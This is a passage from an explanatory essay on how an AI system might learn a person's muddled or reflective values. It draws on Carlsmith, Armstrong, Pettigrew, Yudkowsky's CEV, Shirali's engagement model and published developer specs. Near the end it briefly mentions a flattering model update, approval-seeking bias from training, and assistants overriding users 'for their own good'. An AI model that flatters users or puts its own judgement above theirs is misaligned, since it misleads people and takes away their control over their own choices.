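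Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business, and asks how to compare what we would love and hate as "the different persons we would become". The effect of information depends on who receives it, so a cautious woman and a bold one may hear the same facts about life as a war reporter and draw opposite conclusions. If learning all the facts about every life would also change how cautious someone is, whoever designs the adviser must decide how much of that caution to keep, and that choice may determine what the adviser recommends.

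Rosati also questions the adviser's authority. Murphy compares this to a doubt about the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, which is based on what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Critics asked why an imaginary agreement should bind real people, and a person could likewise ask why the wants of an imaginary self should bind them.

Railton's version offers part of an answer, because his adviser has to consider the actual person's situation. People also willingly defer to a better-informed version of themselves when the change is small, as when someone follows a shopping list they wrote before they were hungry. They have less reason to trust a version of themselves that has lived a thousand lives.

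### Who decides what counts as ideal

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that no one way of idealising a person has special authority, though he is tempted by the view that what is valuable for a person is what their idealised self would value. He contrasts people with a robot that has "maximise paperclips" written in its program. Engineers could make the robot cleverer and check that the line was still there. People have a tangle of feelings, habits and beliefs instead of such a line. The idealisation is supposed to turn that tangle into values, so its designers can't just require that it leave the person's values unchanged.

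Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that is right whatever the person thinks of it. But if someone can't work out what to want for its own sake from facts about the world, having all the facts won't help. Holding them all would also take an enormous mind. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which recommends filling the world with tiny mirrored machines for reasons he can't understand. He would rather have happy puppies, and the galaxy-sized self calls this a terrible mistake. In this example, he would agree with that self if he went through the procedure, but he can't tell from that whether to trust the procedure.

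A second approach uses the person's present views about how to reflect. These views are meta-preferences, so they can conflict as badly as other wants, and Watson's doubt that such wants have special authority applies to them too. People can also be wrong about how to reflect, and a system that treated their choice of method as final could make their errors permanent, as Dai feared.

If the system instead tests whether the person would choose a procedure after idealisation, the test is circular. Many procedures would pass, because each can produce someone who approves of it, as Bob's conversion did.

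In one of Carlsmith's examples, an ordinary person who is an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to the altruist. The altruist can predict that they would be glad to have read it. It isn't obvious whether their ideal self has read the novel, or whether a self that hasn't is missing an insight or avoiding a trap.

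Adding more checks doesn't settle such questions. Suppose a designer defines a person's values as whatever ten copies of them would conclude after thinking for a thousand years. Someone can always ask why the designer didn't use a hundred copies, or have another group check the first group's reasoning. The designer has to stop somewhere, and the choice of where to stop would then help define the person's values.

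Carlsmith considers two replies. The first is that many procedures might converge, so the choice between them would hardly matter. The second is that their results might differ widely but still identify some of the same mistakes. Hardly any plausible version of a person would want to spend their life eating bricks, for example. The second reply is safer because it doesn't depend on convergence, and it lets a system rule out many bad outcomes. It is much less useful to the man choosing between the monastery and the city, because sane versions of him could choose either.

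Carlsmith concludes that such a person must partly create their values by choosing. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2004, writing that people would probably have to find the answer "by making the decision". This is a problem for a value-learning system, which can simulate the man's decision many times but can't treat any one simulation as the decision he has yet to make.

### Where reflection stops

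Even a process the person chose can stop too early. Armstrong's *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes someone who revises their values until they feel no further urge to change them. The final values only have to agree with each other, not with the values the person started with, so a horrible but consistent set would pass.

Armstrong adds that errors make an early stop more likely. Balancing the preservation of cultures with individual freedom is hard, and someone trying to do it can make the problem easy by dropping one of the two values. The remaining values then give them no reason to take it back. Suppose each step of reflection carries a 1% chance of losing one of the values for good. The chance that both survive 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. More reflection would then make the loss more likely, unless something outside the process brought the value back.

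One reader of the essay doubted that values should settle at all, since people and societies have always kept changing theirs. Another suggested that a person's morality should not be allowed to become simpler as it becomes more consistent. Armstrong had proposed something similar, but this restriction could block moral improvement. Someone who applies different moral rules to different races could make their morality both simpler and better by applying one rule to everybody.

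A person can also go wrong without dropping anything by mistake. Armstrong imagined his own values changing in seven stages:

1. He wants to care more about other people.
2. He becomes perfectly impartial between people and cares more about animals.
3. He sees no reason to favour humans and cares equally about all sentient creatures.
4. He finds sentience too vague and extends his concern to all living things.
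5. He finds life vague too, because of cases such as viruses, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. He decides that there is beauty in everything and values everything.
7. He is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He resolves to destroy all life and keep what remains in a world of stasis.

Each version of Armstrong wants to become the next, but the first would be appalled by the last. He doesn't think the final values are justified by having developed from his own, since torture could also make him accept almost anything. Knowing where the path leads gives him a reason to leave it, even though he can't say which step was wrong.

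Some readers thought that a wiser Armstrong would never get so far. The fifth step amounts to valuing whatever is valuable, and a more careful thinker should notice that this is circular. Another reader pointed out that "more altruism" changes its meaning along the way, from caring more about others to counting more things as others. These are good criticisms of the example, but to prevent such drift in general, a designer would need a rule for recognising bad steps, and a step that looks bad beforehand may look like progress afterwards. One reader compared Armstrong's first version to a man in the eighteenth century who refuses to give black people rights because the same argument would give rights to women.

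Agreement among the endpoints wouldn't settle the matter either, because, as another reader observed, it might come from the process more than from the people. For example, a process that led everyone to Armstrong's lifeless world would produce complete agreement.

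## Choosing among a person's reflective versions

Suppose the woman who was undecided about meat inherits her uncle's farm and asks an assistant what to do with it. She could keep raising animals (option A), grow vegetables instead (B), or turn the farm into an animal sanctuary (C). The assistant works out three versions of her that reflection could produce, how likely each is, and how each would score the options. The numbers are invented:

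| Version | Probability | A: animals | B: vegetables | C: sanctuary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Version 1 has concluded that raising animals well is honourable work. Versions 2 and 3 have concluded that killing animals is wrong and differ only slightly about vegetables. The assistant can't point to a mistake in any of the three versions, so it needs a rule for choosing among them.

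### Three rules and three answers

If the assistant follows the most probable version, she keeps the animals. If each version gets one vote, the sanctuary wins by two to one. The assistant could also multiply each score by the version's probability and add the results:

- **A:** 0.5 × 10 = 5
- **B:** 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8
- **C:** 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 5

Now the vegetables win, although no version ranks them first. As with any sum, this assumes that the scores share a common scale.

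The answers also depend on how the assistant counts versions. Versions 2 and 3 are so alike that it might merge them into one version with a probability of 0.5 and a score of 5.6 for vegetables, the weighted average of their scores. Or it might split version 1 into a woman who keeps sheep and one who keeps pigs, each with a probability of 0.25 and the same scores as version 1.

| Rule | Three versions | 2 and 3 merged | 1 split in two |
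|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable version | A | A and C tie | C |
| One vote each | C | A and C tie | A and C tie |
| Sum with equal weights | C | B | B |
| Sum weighted by probability | B | B | B |

Only the last rule gives the same answer in every case, because splitting a version also splits its weight. The other rules need a way to decide when two versions are different enough to count separately. A designer who simulated a thousand versions and gave each a vote would partly determine the result by choosing which thousand to simulate.

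### Where the weights could come from

Even with a weighted sum, the winning option depends on the weights. If the ratio between the weights of versions 2 and 3 stays fixed, A wins when version 1 has more than about 58% of the total weight, B wins when it has between about 42% and 58%, and C wins when it has less than about 42%.

The assistant could weight the versions by how likely the woman is to reach each one, but that is different from how much she should trust them. Version 1 may be the most likely only because the farm is closer than the sanctuary and she would visit it first. The probabilities also depend on whether the assistant imagines her reading for a month or working with animals for ten years.

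Giving more weight to the versions that resemble her now would avoid letting someone very unlike her direct her life. But someone has to decide which versions are closer. Version 1 might share her memories and sense of humour but no longer worry about animal pain, while version 2 might still worry about it but have fallen out with her family. Favouring closeness also counts against changes that people want. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything he does but would like to value it a little less. The weighting would favour a Giang who values seriousness as much as he does now over the slightly more frivolous one he wants to become.

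The assistant could instead favour the versions that reflected best, which is probably what most people mean when they ask what they would want on reflection. But it would then need a standard of good reflection, and the versions may not share one. Version 2 may think that months of sending lambs to slaughter dulled version 1's feelings, while version 1 may think that nobody can judge farming without having done it.

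A designer could combine all three sources, but would then have to decide how to weigh likelihood against closeness and quality.

### Agreement, or the nearest version

A more cautious assistant could act only where every version agrees. This rule can't rank the woman's three options, because the versions disagree about every pair. But suppose a quarry company offers to buy the land, and every version scores a sale at 1. All three versions prefer vegetables to selling, so the assistant can advise her not to sell.

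Yudkowsky's CEV applies the same rule to humanity as a whole. In Arbital's example, the AI would stop people from being turned into paperclips but let them choose their own pizza toppings. According to Arbital, if the extrapolated wishes agreed on nothing, that would suggest that the designers had chosen a silly way to extrapolate them.

Agreement becomes rarer as the assistant considers more versions, because each has a veto. One unlikely version that hated vegetables more than quarries could block the advice. Leaving a question alone may also be impossible, since the farm has to be used for something. Arbital gives the example of two people who want different juices from a helper who can bring only one. It suggests looking for a juice they both like. If there isn't one, the helper should toss a coin to decide who gets their way, then choose a juice that person likes and the other doesn't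 much mind. By Arbital's approach, vegetables look like a reasonable choice for the farm.

Another cautious rule is to follow the version nearest to the present woman. If that were version 3, she would open a sanctuary, although she had only a 20% chance of becoming that version. The rule also favors versions who have reflected least. A version who had reflected for five minutes would probably be nearer than any of the three, so the designer would have to set a minimum amount of reflection.

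### Bargaining in a parliament

The versions could also bargain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a parliamentary model for people who are uncertain between ethical theories that share no common measure. One attraction, according to Arbital, is that much of a theory's limited influence can go toward a decision that matters greatly under that theory.

The assistant could adapt this by giving each version seats in proportion to its probability. Version 1 would then hold half the seats and versions 2 and 3 would share the other half, so every vote between two options would end in a tie and the versions would have to negotiate. They could trade across decisions, so that version 3, for example, might give way on the farm in return for a promise that the woman will live near her mother.

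What each version will accept depends on what happens if the talks fail. According to Arbital, Bostrom's original proposal gave each party a chance of becoming dictator. Here that would mean an even chance of A or C, which is worth 5 to every version. Vegetables are worth 6, 6 and 5 to versions 1, 2 and 3, so version 3 would gain nothing by agreeing to them. But all three would accept a lottery with a 90% chance of vegetables and a 10% chance of the sanctuary, which is worth 5.4, 6.4 and 5.5.

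Suppose version 3 scored vegetables at 4. The scores of versions 1 and 3 would then add up to 10 for every option, so no deal could give both more than 5. The weighted sum would still choose vegetables, which would score 5.6, and override version 3. Bargaining protects version 3 from this and, like the Nash product, doesn't require a common scale.

Thomas Cederborg found a serious fault in using a random dictator as the fallback, and a 2023 note in Arbital's entry accepts his objection. If 1% of the parties sincerely want to harm the rest, and the harm would be 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good, the others would expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 from choosing a dictator at random. They would therefore do better to give the 1% everything they asked for in return for not being harmed. One person's versions could include a party like this, such as a version who had come to believe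 that she deserved punishment.

A designer could use a different fallback, but that choice also affects the result. If the farm stayed as it is when talks failed, version 1 would already have its favourite outcome, so it would reject every offer.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

The woman will become at most one of her three versions. Pettigrew studies a related problem, in which a person's selves exist one after another. He had struggled for more than ten years to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change his values.

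Pettigrew treats a person as something like a company made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. The present self makes decisions for the whole company using its own beliefs about the world, but it uses a weighted average of all the selves' utilities. The value of an action *a* is:

V(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *a*) Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ Uₛ,ᵢ(*a*, *s*)

Here P(*s* | *a*) is the probability the present self assigns to world state *s* if it chooses *a*. Uₛ,ᵢ is the person's utility function at time *i* in that state, and αₛ,ᵢ is the weight given to that self.

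One of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. Police work allows little self-direction, which would frustrate her now, but she expects it to make her value conformity more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her present and future selves would both rate the conservation job at 7, while her present self would rate the police job at 3 and her future self would rate it at 8. If her future self's rating has weight *w* and her present self's has weight 1 − *w*, the police job scores 3(1 − *w*) + 8*w*, which is more than 7 only if *w* is above 0.8.

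Like Bykvist, Pettigrew counts each future self's rating only for the life that self would lead. He defends this with an example involving two imaginary pills. The first makes him love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The second makes him hate both, but hate the ice cream slightly less. He can have either the first pill followed by sorbet or the second followed by ice cream. Whichever pill he takes, he will then prefer ice cream to sorbet, yet he should obviously take the first pill and enjoy the sorbet. Whether he would be glad or sorry afterwards is therefore a poor guide to which option he should choose.

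This helps with the farm if the woman's choice will shape what she becomes. Suppose keeping animals would turn her into version 1 and opening a sanctuary would turn her into version 2. Each version would rate her own life at 10, so their ratings tie. If she now rates keeping animals at 6 and the sanctuary at 4, and gives equal weight to her present and future selves, keeping animals scores higher, with an average of 8 against 7.

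Pettigrew bases the weights on Derek Parfit's idea that we have more reason to care about selves with whom we are closely connected. Pettigrew considers connections through shared memories and beliefs, shared values, and sacrifices by one self that benefit another. Such sacrifices can give past selves some weight, although Brandt thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew compares a past self to a grandmother, now dead, who gave up her own interests to educate her granddaughter. The granddaughter may reasonably give weight to her grandmother's wish that she go to university, and people may likewise give weight to the wishes of earlier selves who worked for what they have now. The weight given to past selves matters to a value-learning system because most of its evidence comes from them.

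The system also has to recognise when a new self has appeared. Pettigrew considers Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill has probably kept his old values and is tempted to act against them. Brenda's values, by contrast, have changed. She finds God while looking at a sculpture in the Vatican and asks for a priest after a car accident on the way home.

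Pettigrew objects to giving every self equal weight, though it might seem fairer, because people would then have to make decisions on behalf of selves with whom they share almost nothing, and could feel alienated from their own choices. He finds few rational limits on the weights a person may choose, and mostly offers considerations for choosing them. He also assumes that every state of the world contains the same number of selves, and acknowledges that a complete theory would have to drop this assumption. His theory therefore doesn't yet provide a way to count reflective versions when their number depends on how finely a designer divides them.

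### What a person can't know beforehand

L. A. Paul, another philosopher, questions whether people can make such decisions rationally. She focuses on transformative experiences, which teach someone what a new kind of experience is like and change them as a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love, which can change a person's plans and which people and activities they prefer. If the only way to learn what being a parent is like is to become one, then someone deciding whether to have a child doesn't know how much they would value it. They therefore can't calculate which choice is better.

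Pettigrew answers that people can treat the unknown value of becoming a parent like any other uncertainty. Suppose 30% of parents value parenthood at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. A person who expects to be like other parents can calculate an expected value of 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8 and compare it with the value of staying childless.

Paul objects that such a choice would be inauthentic, because the person would set aside their own perspective for "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". Pettigrew replies that the person consults the statistics only as evidence about their own values. He distinguishes this from following the majority's moral views, which aren't evidence about one's own. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects that decisions should rest on knowledge, and these probabilities don't amount to it. Pettigrew agrees that copying a single statistic isn't justified.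 But he thinks someone who knows they are anxious, for example, can decide rationally by adjusting the figures for how anxious people tend to find parenthood.

His reply works well as an answer about calculation, but it is less reassuring when a machine does the calculating. The assistant would predict the woman's versions largely from what happened to other people who worked on farms or in sanctuaries, so she might see its recommendation as a description of the average person in her position. Paul proposes asking whether the person wants to discover what the new life is like, whatever it turns out to be. Pettigrew objects that this ignores everything else the person cares about, such as the moral value of the outcome. But the assistant could still usefully ask the woman this question, because she can answer it now.

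### Who chooses the rule

Letting the woman choose among these rules may not settle the question, though she seems the obvious person to ask because it is her farm and none of the three versions exists. She went to the assistant because she was undecided, and her views about the rules may be just as muddled. She might like voting because it sounds fair, then see that it leads to a sanctuary and prefer to add up the scores.

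Asking the versions to choose a rule doesn't help, because each rule selects itself. Each version would score the rules by their results. Version 1 would give "follow the most probable version" 10, the weighted sum 6 and voting 0, while versions 2 and 3 would score voting highest. If the most probable version decides, the assistant will follow the most probable version. If the three versions vote, they choose voting. If the assistant adds up their scores by weight, it chooses the weighted sum.

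*Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) notes that a person's higher-order preferences, here her preferences about how to decide, may also differ before and after a transformative experience, so neither set is neutral. Pettigrew separately rejects a theory that lets higher-order preferences settle the choice, because it gives them a veto over everything else the person values.

Pettigrew's theory stops the regress by letting the present self set the weights, but the present self keeps changing, and the weights may change with it. He imagines someone who pays for a ticket to the musical *Hamilton* in the morning, then pays again in the afternoon to swap it for a ticket to *In the Heights* that was free all along. He argues that this doesn't show the person is irrational, because no other preferences would have served them better in every situation. For example, if the morning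 choice had been final, a steady preference for *In the Heights* would have been worse by the morning self's standards. Even if he is right, an assistant that followed each new present self could still convert the farm to a sanctuary and back at great expense.

Giving the present woman a smaller role is easier to defend. She could reject the rules she finds unacceptable, such as any that lets a very unlikely version force concessions from the others, and the assistant could act where the remaining rules give the same answer. They would all support refusing the quarry's offer, but would probably give different answers about what to do with the farm.

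### Finding the right version or making one

How the assistant should treat the remaining disagreement depends on whether one of the versions is correct. If one is, the assistant should weight each version by the probability that it is *right*. This may differ from the probability that she would *become* that version, because a person can be likely to end up wrong.

Suppose the figures of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are the chances that each version is right. Growing vegetables is then a sensible hedge, with an expected score of 5.8. But the assistant would do much better to find out which version is right before it acts, because it could then choose an option which that version scores at 10. So it should put considerable effort into further reflection, for example by arranging for her to work in both places. With good enough evidence, it might advise her against the choice she was leaning towards.

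Anyone who takes this stance has to explain what makes a version right, and Carlsmith doubts that any way of idealising a person is privileged. Someone who believes in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's wants could say the right version is the one with true beliefs about killing animals. But the assistant would then be investigating ethics more than the woman's wants.

Carlsmith suggests instead that she must partly create the answer by choosing. On this view, her versions are possible advisers, and she can decide how far to trust each one. He describes a friend who was distressed to think that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self and the parts of him that had produced it.

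An assistant that took this view would describe the versions to her, explain how each reached its conclusions, and let her decide. More simulation would help only until she understood the alternatives. Vegetables would also lose their appeal as a hedge, since there would be no hidden right answer to hedge against. She would have to want that life for itself.

One objection is that a choice with no standard behind it looks arbitrary. Carlsmith admits that he can't fully explain how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one, but he points out that the person making it isn't indifferent, as they would be between two identical tins of soup. In practice, the assistant might also bias the answer by how it describes the versions or which one it describes first. It could reduce this influence by varying the order and letting the person question each version, but it couldn't remove it completely.

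Someone unsure which stance is right might still argue for trusting reflection. If careful reflection would lead to one answer, they gain by following it. If it could lead anywhere, they lose nothing, because no answer is better than another. A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that the argument works only for people whose values are still unformed. The woman has little to lose by letting reflection shape her view of farming. Her uncle, who had farmed for forty years and never doubted that it was good work, could have lost a conviction he thought worth fighting for.

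## Acting before the muddle is resolved

While the woman decides what to do with her uncle's farm, the animals still need feeding and the quarry company wants a reply. Her assistant has to do something, even if it only waits. A value-learning system will often be in this position, because no way of combining wants or choosing among reflective versions of a person settles every conflict.

### Rules for a system that doesn't know

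Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that spread and muddle both add to the "chaos" in a system, and that when there is too much chaos, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess. It should then call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

Yudkowsky also demanded more certainty for "do this" than for "don't do that", because it takes more influence to steer people into one narrow future than to keep them out of one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

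Uneven stakes can justify the same rule. Suppose an action is worth 10 if the person wants it and −50 if they don't. A system should take it only if the chance that they want it is above five in six, the break-even point (5/6 × 10 = 1/6 × 50), so a chance of harm above one in six is reason enough to block it. This argument weakens when doing nothing could be as harmful as a mistake, for example when someone needs urgent treatment.

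When the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, Yudkowsky wanted the system to leave options open and wait. The assistant might therefore suggest renting the land to a neighbour for a year instead of selling the flock.

Later in the same essay, he removed some of these rules from the core design. He had come to see the rules on coherence and influence, including the stricter standard for "do this", as rules for a pleasant world to live in, while the core design was meant for asking people what they wanted built. If it started with rules that required wide agreement, people might find it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He was open to restoring the rules if they didn't cause this problem. He didn't mention the rule against guessing, and it still makes sense as a safety measure.

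An everyday assistant needs milder versions of these rules. People are torn about something most days. An assistant that shut down each time would be useless, and it can usually ask the user instead.

### When a question is worth asking

In an example with invented numbers, an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to a person, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1 for time and annoyance. Without asking, acting and doing nothing are both worth 0 on average. If the person's answer is completely reliable, the system acts only when the action is good, which happens half the time, so asking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If the answer depends only on how the system words the question, it carries no information, and asking is worth −1.

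Most answers fall in between. If an answer is right with probability *q*, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely, asking and following the answer is worth 10*q* − 6. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the answer is right more than 60% of the time.

Asking also becomes less useful as the system grows more confident. If the answer is reliable and the action has probability *p* of being good, asking is worth 10*p* − 1, while acting without asking is worth 20*p* − 10. Asking is best when *p* is between 10% and 90%. Above 90%, the system should act without asking, and below 10% it should do nothing.

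Muddled wants make it harder to know how reliable a person's answer is. An assistant could ask the woman whether she wants to continue her uncle's life's work, or whether she wants to keep sending lambs to slaughter. If she would say yes to the first question and no to the second, the assistant would learn little from either answer about what she wants done with the farm.

A question can also create the preference it seems to reveal. After agreeing to continue her uncle's life's work, the woman may start to think of herself as a farmer, and a year later she may be glad she kept the animals. But she might have been just as glad to have chosen the sanctuary if the assistant had asked the other question.

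Developers could check for this by randomly assigning similar people different wordings of a question and comparing their answers. If the wording makes a large difference, the system should treat any single answer as weak evidence. It could also ask about things the person is more likely to know already. The woman may have no settled view on the farm's future but know that she couldn't take a lamb to the slaughterhouse herself.

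### Choosing without a complete ranking

Even if questions don't produce a complete ranking, the system can still choose any option that no other available option clearly beats. All three of the woman's reflective versions preferred vegetables to selling the land to the quarry, so this rule excludes the sale. If the assistant can't rank animals, vegetables and a sanctuary, the rule allows any of them. A stricter rule, which accepted only an option that clearly beats all the others, would leave the assistant with nothing to choose. Bernheim and Rangel's cautious method produces incomplete rankings of this kind.

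The rule is sensible for a single choice but can go wrong over a series. Suppose the man who wants both quiet and excitement rents a room in the monastery for $500 a month. He can't rank it against a flat in the city, even if the rents differ by $50.

| Month | Offer | Why the rule allows the move | Where he lives afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | City flat | He doesn't rank the flat below the $500 room | City flat |
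| 2 | The same monastery room, now $550 | He doesn't rank the $550 room below the flat | Monastery, at $550 |

He is back in his old room and paying $50 more, which is clearly worse than never having moved. Unlike the professor's, his preferences aren't circular. The rule doesn't require these moves, but it permits them, and a system that picks freely among permitted options could easily make both.

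Thornley's rule against accepting anything worse than an option already turned down prevents this, as long as the system has a record that the man gave up the room at $500. If it had both offers in advance, it could also compare whole plans and find that staying is better than moving out and back.

Remembering past choices can lead the system to treat people with the same wants differently. A second man with the same wants, who had always lived in the flat, could take the $550 room, while the first man could not. The memory can also become outdated. If the flat floods, the first man may clearly prefer the $550 room to staying there, and it would make no sense to refuse it because of an old offer that no longer exists. The system should therefore use its memory to choose among options that no available option beats, but never to rule out all of them.

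When several options remain, the system can favour the one that is easiest to undo. If the woman keeps the sheep for another year, she can still open a sanctuary later, but if she sells them for slaughter, she can't get them back.

### When users have to steer the system

Many systems learn what people want only from what they click on and ignore. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies what it takes for a user to steer such a system when it is built to maximise engagement. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user has a considered self that decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive self that decides for how long.

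The model is a Stackelberg game, in which some players commit to a strategy first and another player then makes its best reply. The users commit first to how often they will engage with each type of item. The algorithm is given these strategies, uses each response to update its estimate of the user's type, and recommends the items predicted to hold that user's attention longest over time.

In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The platform gains more from the singer's songs because they keep people listening longer. The worker can refuse these songs to show the platform what she wants, but she then misses any enjoyment they would have given her.

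Let *r*(*b*) be her reward from calm music, *r*(*a*) her smaller reward from the singer, and γ the factor, below 1, by which she discounts each later step. If she always accepts the singer, she gets *r*(*a*) at every step. If she refuses once, she gets nothing now and *r*(*b*) at every later step. One refusal is enough because users who prefer the singer never refuse. Refusing is therefore better if γ is greater than *r*(*a*)/*r*(*b*). Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps the user takes into account:

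1/(1 − γ) > *r*(*b*)/(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 5, the worker has to look more than 2 steps ahead. This rises to more than 5 steps if the singer is worth 8, and more than 10 steps if the singer is worth 9. A user who doesn't look that far ahead accepts the singer every time and serves the platform's goal instead of her own. The threshold matters when other users' habits make the singer a strong default. If enough users share the worker's interests, the algorithm will recommend calm music without any sacrifice from her.

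Shirali then adds a small button that takes a little effort to press and signals that the user isn't interested. The worker can press it and still listen to the singer some of the time, so sending the signal no longer costs her the whole reward. The horizon she needs falls to:

(*r*(*b*) − *k* × *r*(*a*) + *c*)/(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))

Here *c* is the cost of pressing the button, and *k* is how long calm music holds her attention divided by how long the singer does. With rewards of 10 and 8, a cost of 1 and a singer who holds her attention twice as long as calm music, the threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The button helps less when the impulse is stronger. If the singer holds her attention ten times as long, the threshold falls only to 4.6, even with *c* = 0.

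These are mathematical results, not measurements of real users. Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm fully knows their strategies. The first assumption is a serious limitation for muddled wants, since someone who can't decide between calm music and the singer has no settled preference to steer the algorithm towards. But many people know what they want and don't show it in their behaviour, and an easy-to-press button could help them. Shirali also notes that the same worker may want to hear the singer while relaxing later, so a system shouldn't treat one session's signals as a permanent preference.

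### What developers tell their assistants to do

Companies that release AI assistants have published rules for balancing what a user asks for against what may be good for them. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally", consider the user's deeper goals and long-term wellbeing, and respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should still try to fix it that way.

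Anthropic considers it acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can supply it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but not to assume too much about what the person "really" wants.

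This test works well when a moment's thought would settle the matter, as it probably would for the programmer. It helps less when reflection could lead someone to incompatible answers. Anthropic provides no formula for such cases and generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because rules often don't cover every situation.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on who gave an instruction and when. Its October 2025 edition ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed "root" rules come first, then its system-level rules, then developers' and users' instructions, and last, guidelines that context alone can override. OpenAI puts as many of its own instructions as possible at the lowest level, partly to avoid paternalism. OpenAI wants models to ask clarifying questions where appropriate, and to default to inaction if two root rules conflict.

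A later message normally replaces an earlier one with the same authority. Applied literally, this rule would favour Alice's request for cake over her earlier request that the assistant refuse it. But the assistant is also supposed to follow the intention behind instructions, and Alice gave her first instruction for exactly this situation. Ranking messages by authority settles conflicts between people more clearly than conflicts within one person.

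According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added rules to its Model Spec in September 2025 for assistants that take actions in the world. These assistants should stay within a scope agreed with the user, prefer reversible approaches, and minimise and disclose irreversible actions. The rules apply Yudkowsky's advice about keeping options open to ordinary tasks. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section that discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Users can't override root rules, so someone who wanted such reliance couldn't get an exception by asking for it. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in August 2026, including its guidance on relationships with teenagers.

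All of these statements describe what the companies intend. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, and OpenAI admitted something similar about its models in the October 2025 edition. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an example of the gap between published rules and behaviour.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured this gap for OpenAI's models. They used 596 short test conversations covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times from 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking passed 89%, and the newest model they reported, GPT-5.4 Thinking, passed 87%.

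The comparison suggests that newer models follow the rules more closely, though the rules had changed since OpenAI trained the older ones. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the tests aren't weighted by importance or by how often each situation arises. The tests also leave out tasks in which an assistant takes actions, and Guo and Wolfe plan to add longer conversations. The tests measure whether a response follows the Model Spec, so they can't show whether users who thought about the help for a month would endorse it.

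### Caution and paternalism

An assistant that takes no action still favours some wants over others. If it leaves the woman's alarm as she sets it, she will keep switching it off every morning and won't go running. That may be the right result, but it favours her wish to switch off the alarm over her wish to run.

Options can also expire. Suppose the woman with the farm has narrowed her choice to animals or a sanctuary and is equally likely to settle on either. If the one she settles on is worth 10 and the other is worth 0, committing now is worth 5 on average. Renting out the land for a year while she decides reduces the value by 2, so waiting is worth 8. But the sanctuary needs a grant, and there is a probability *x* that the charity will withdraw it during the year. Waiting is then worth 8 − 5*x*, so she would do better to commit now if *x* is above 60%. A year of living on rent might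 also change what she wants.

Deference has another drawback when someone wants help with the conflict itself. A smoker who asks for help quitting gains little if the assistant responds to every craving by asking what they would like to do. Anthropic recognises this type of problem when it tells Claude that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe".

The opposite danger is that an assistant will decide it knows better than the person it is helping. Yudkowsky thought that people helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. He argued that people predict each other too unreliably and are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If the friend has heard their argument and still disagrees, they should accept the friend's decision.

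Yudkowsky did not apply this rule to very powerful machines. He imagined giving Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous but grants it anyway when Fred tells it to stop arguing. He didn't count this as helping Fred, and he saw little moral difference between killing someone with a genie and with a gun. A machine might predict people better than their friends can and not be prone to meddling. But training can give it other biases, such as approval-seeking, and a widely used assistant would repeat the same misjudgement with many people.

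In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, the main author of Anthropic's constitution, said that we like people "looking out for us without being paternalistic". These two aims conflict when looking out for someone means resisting what they are asking for now.

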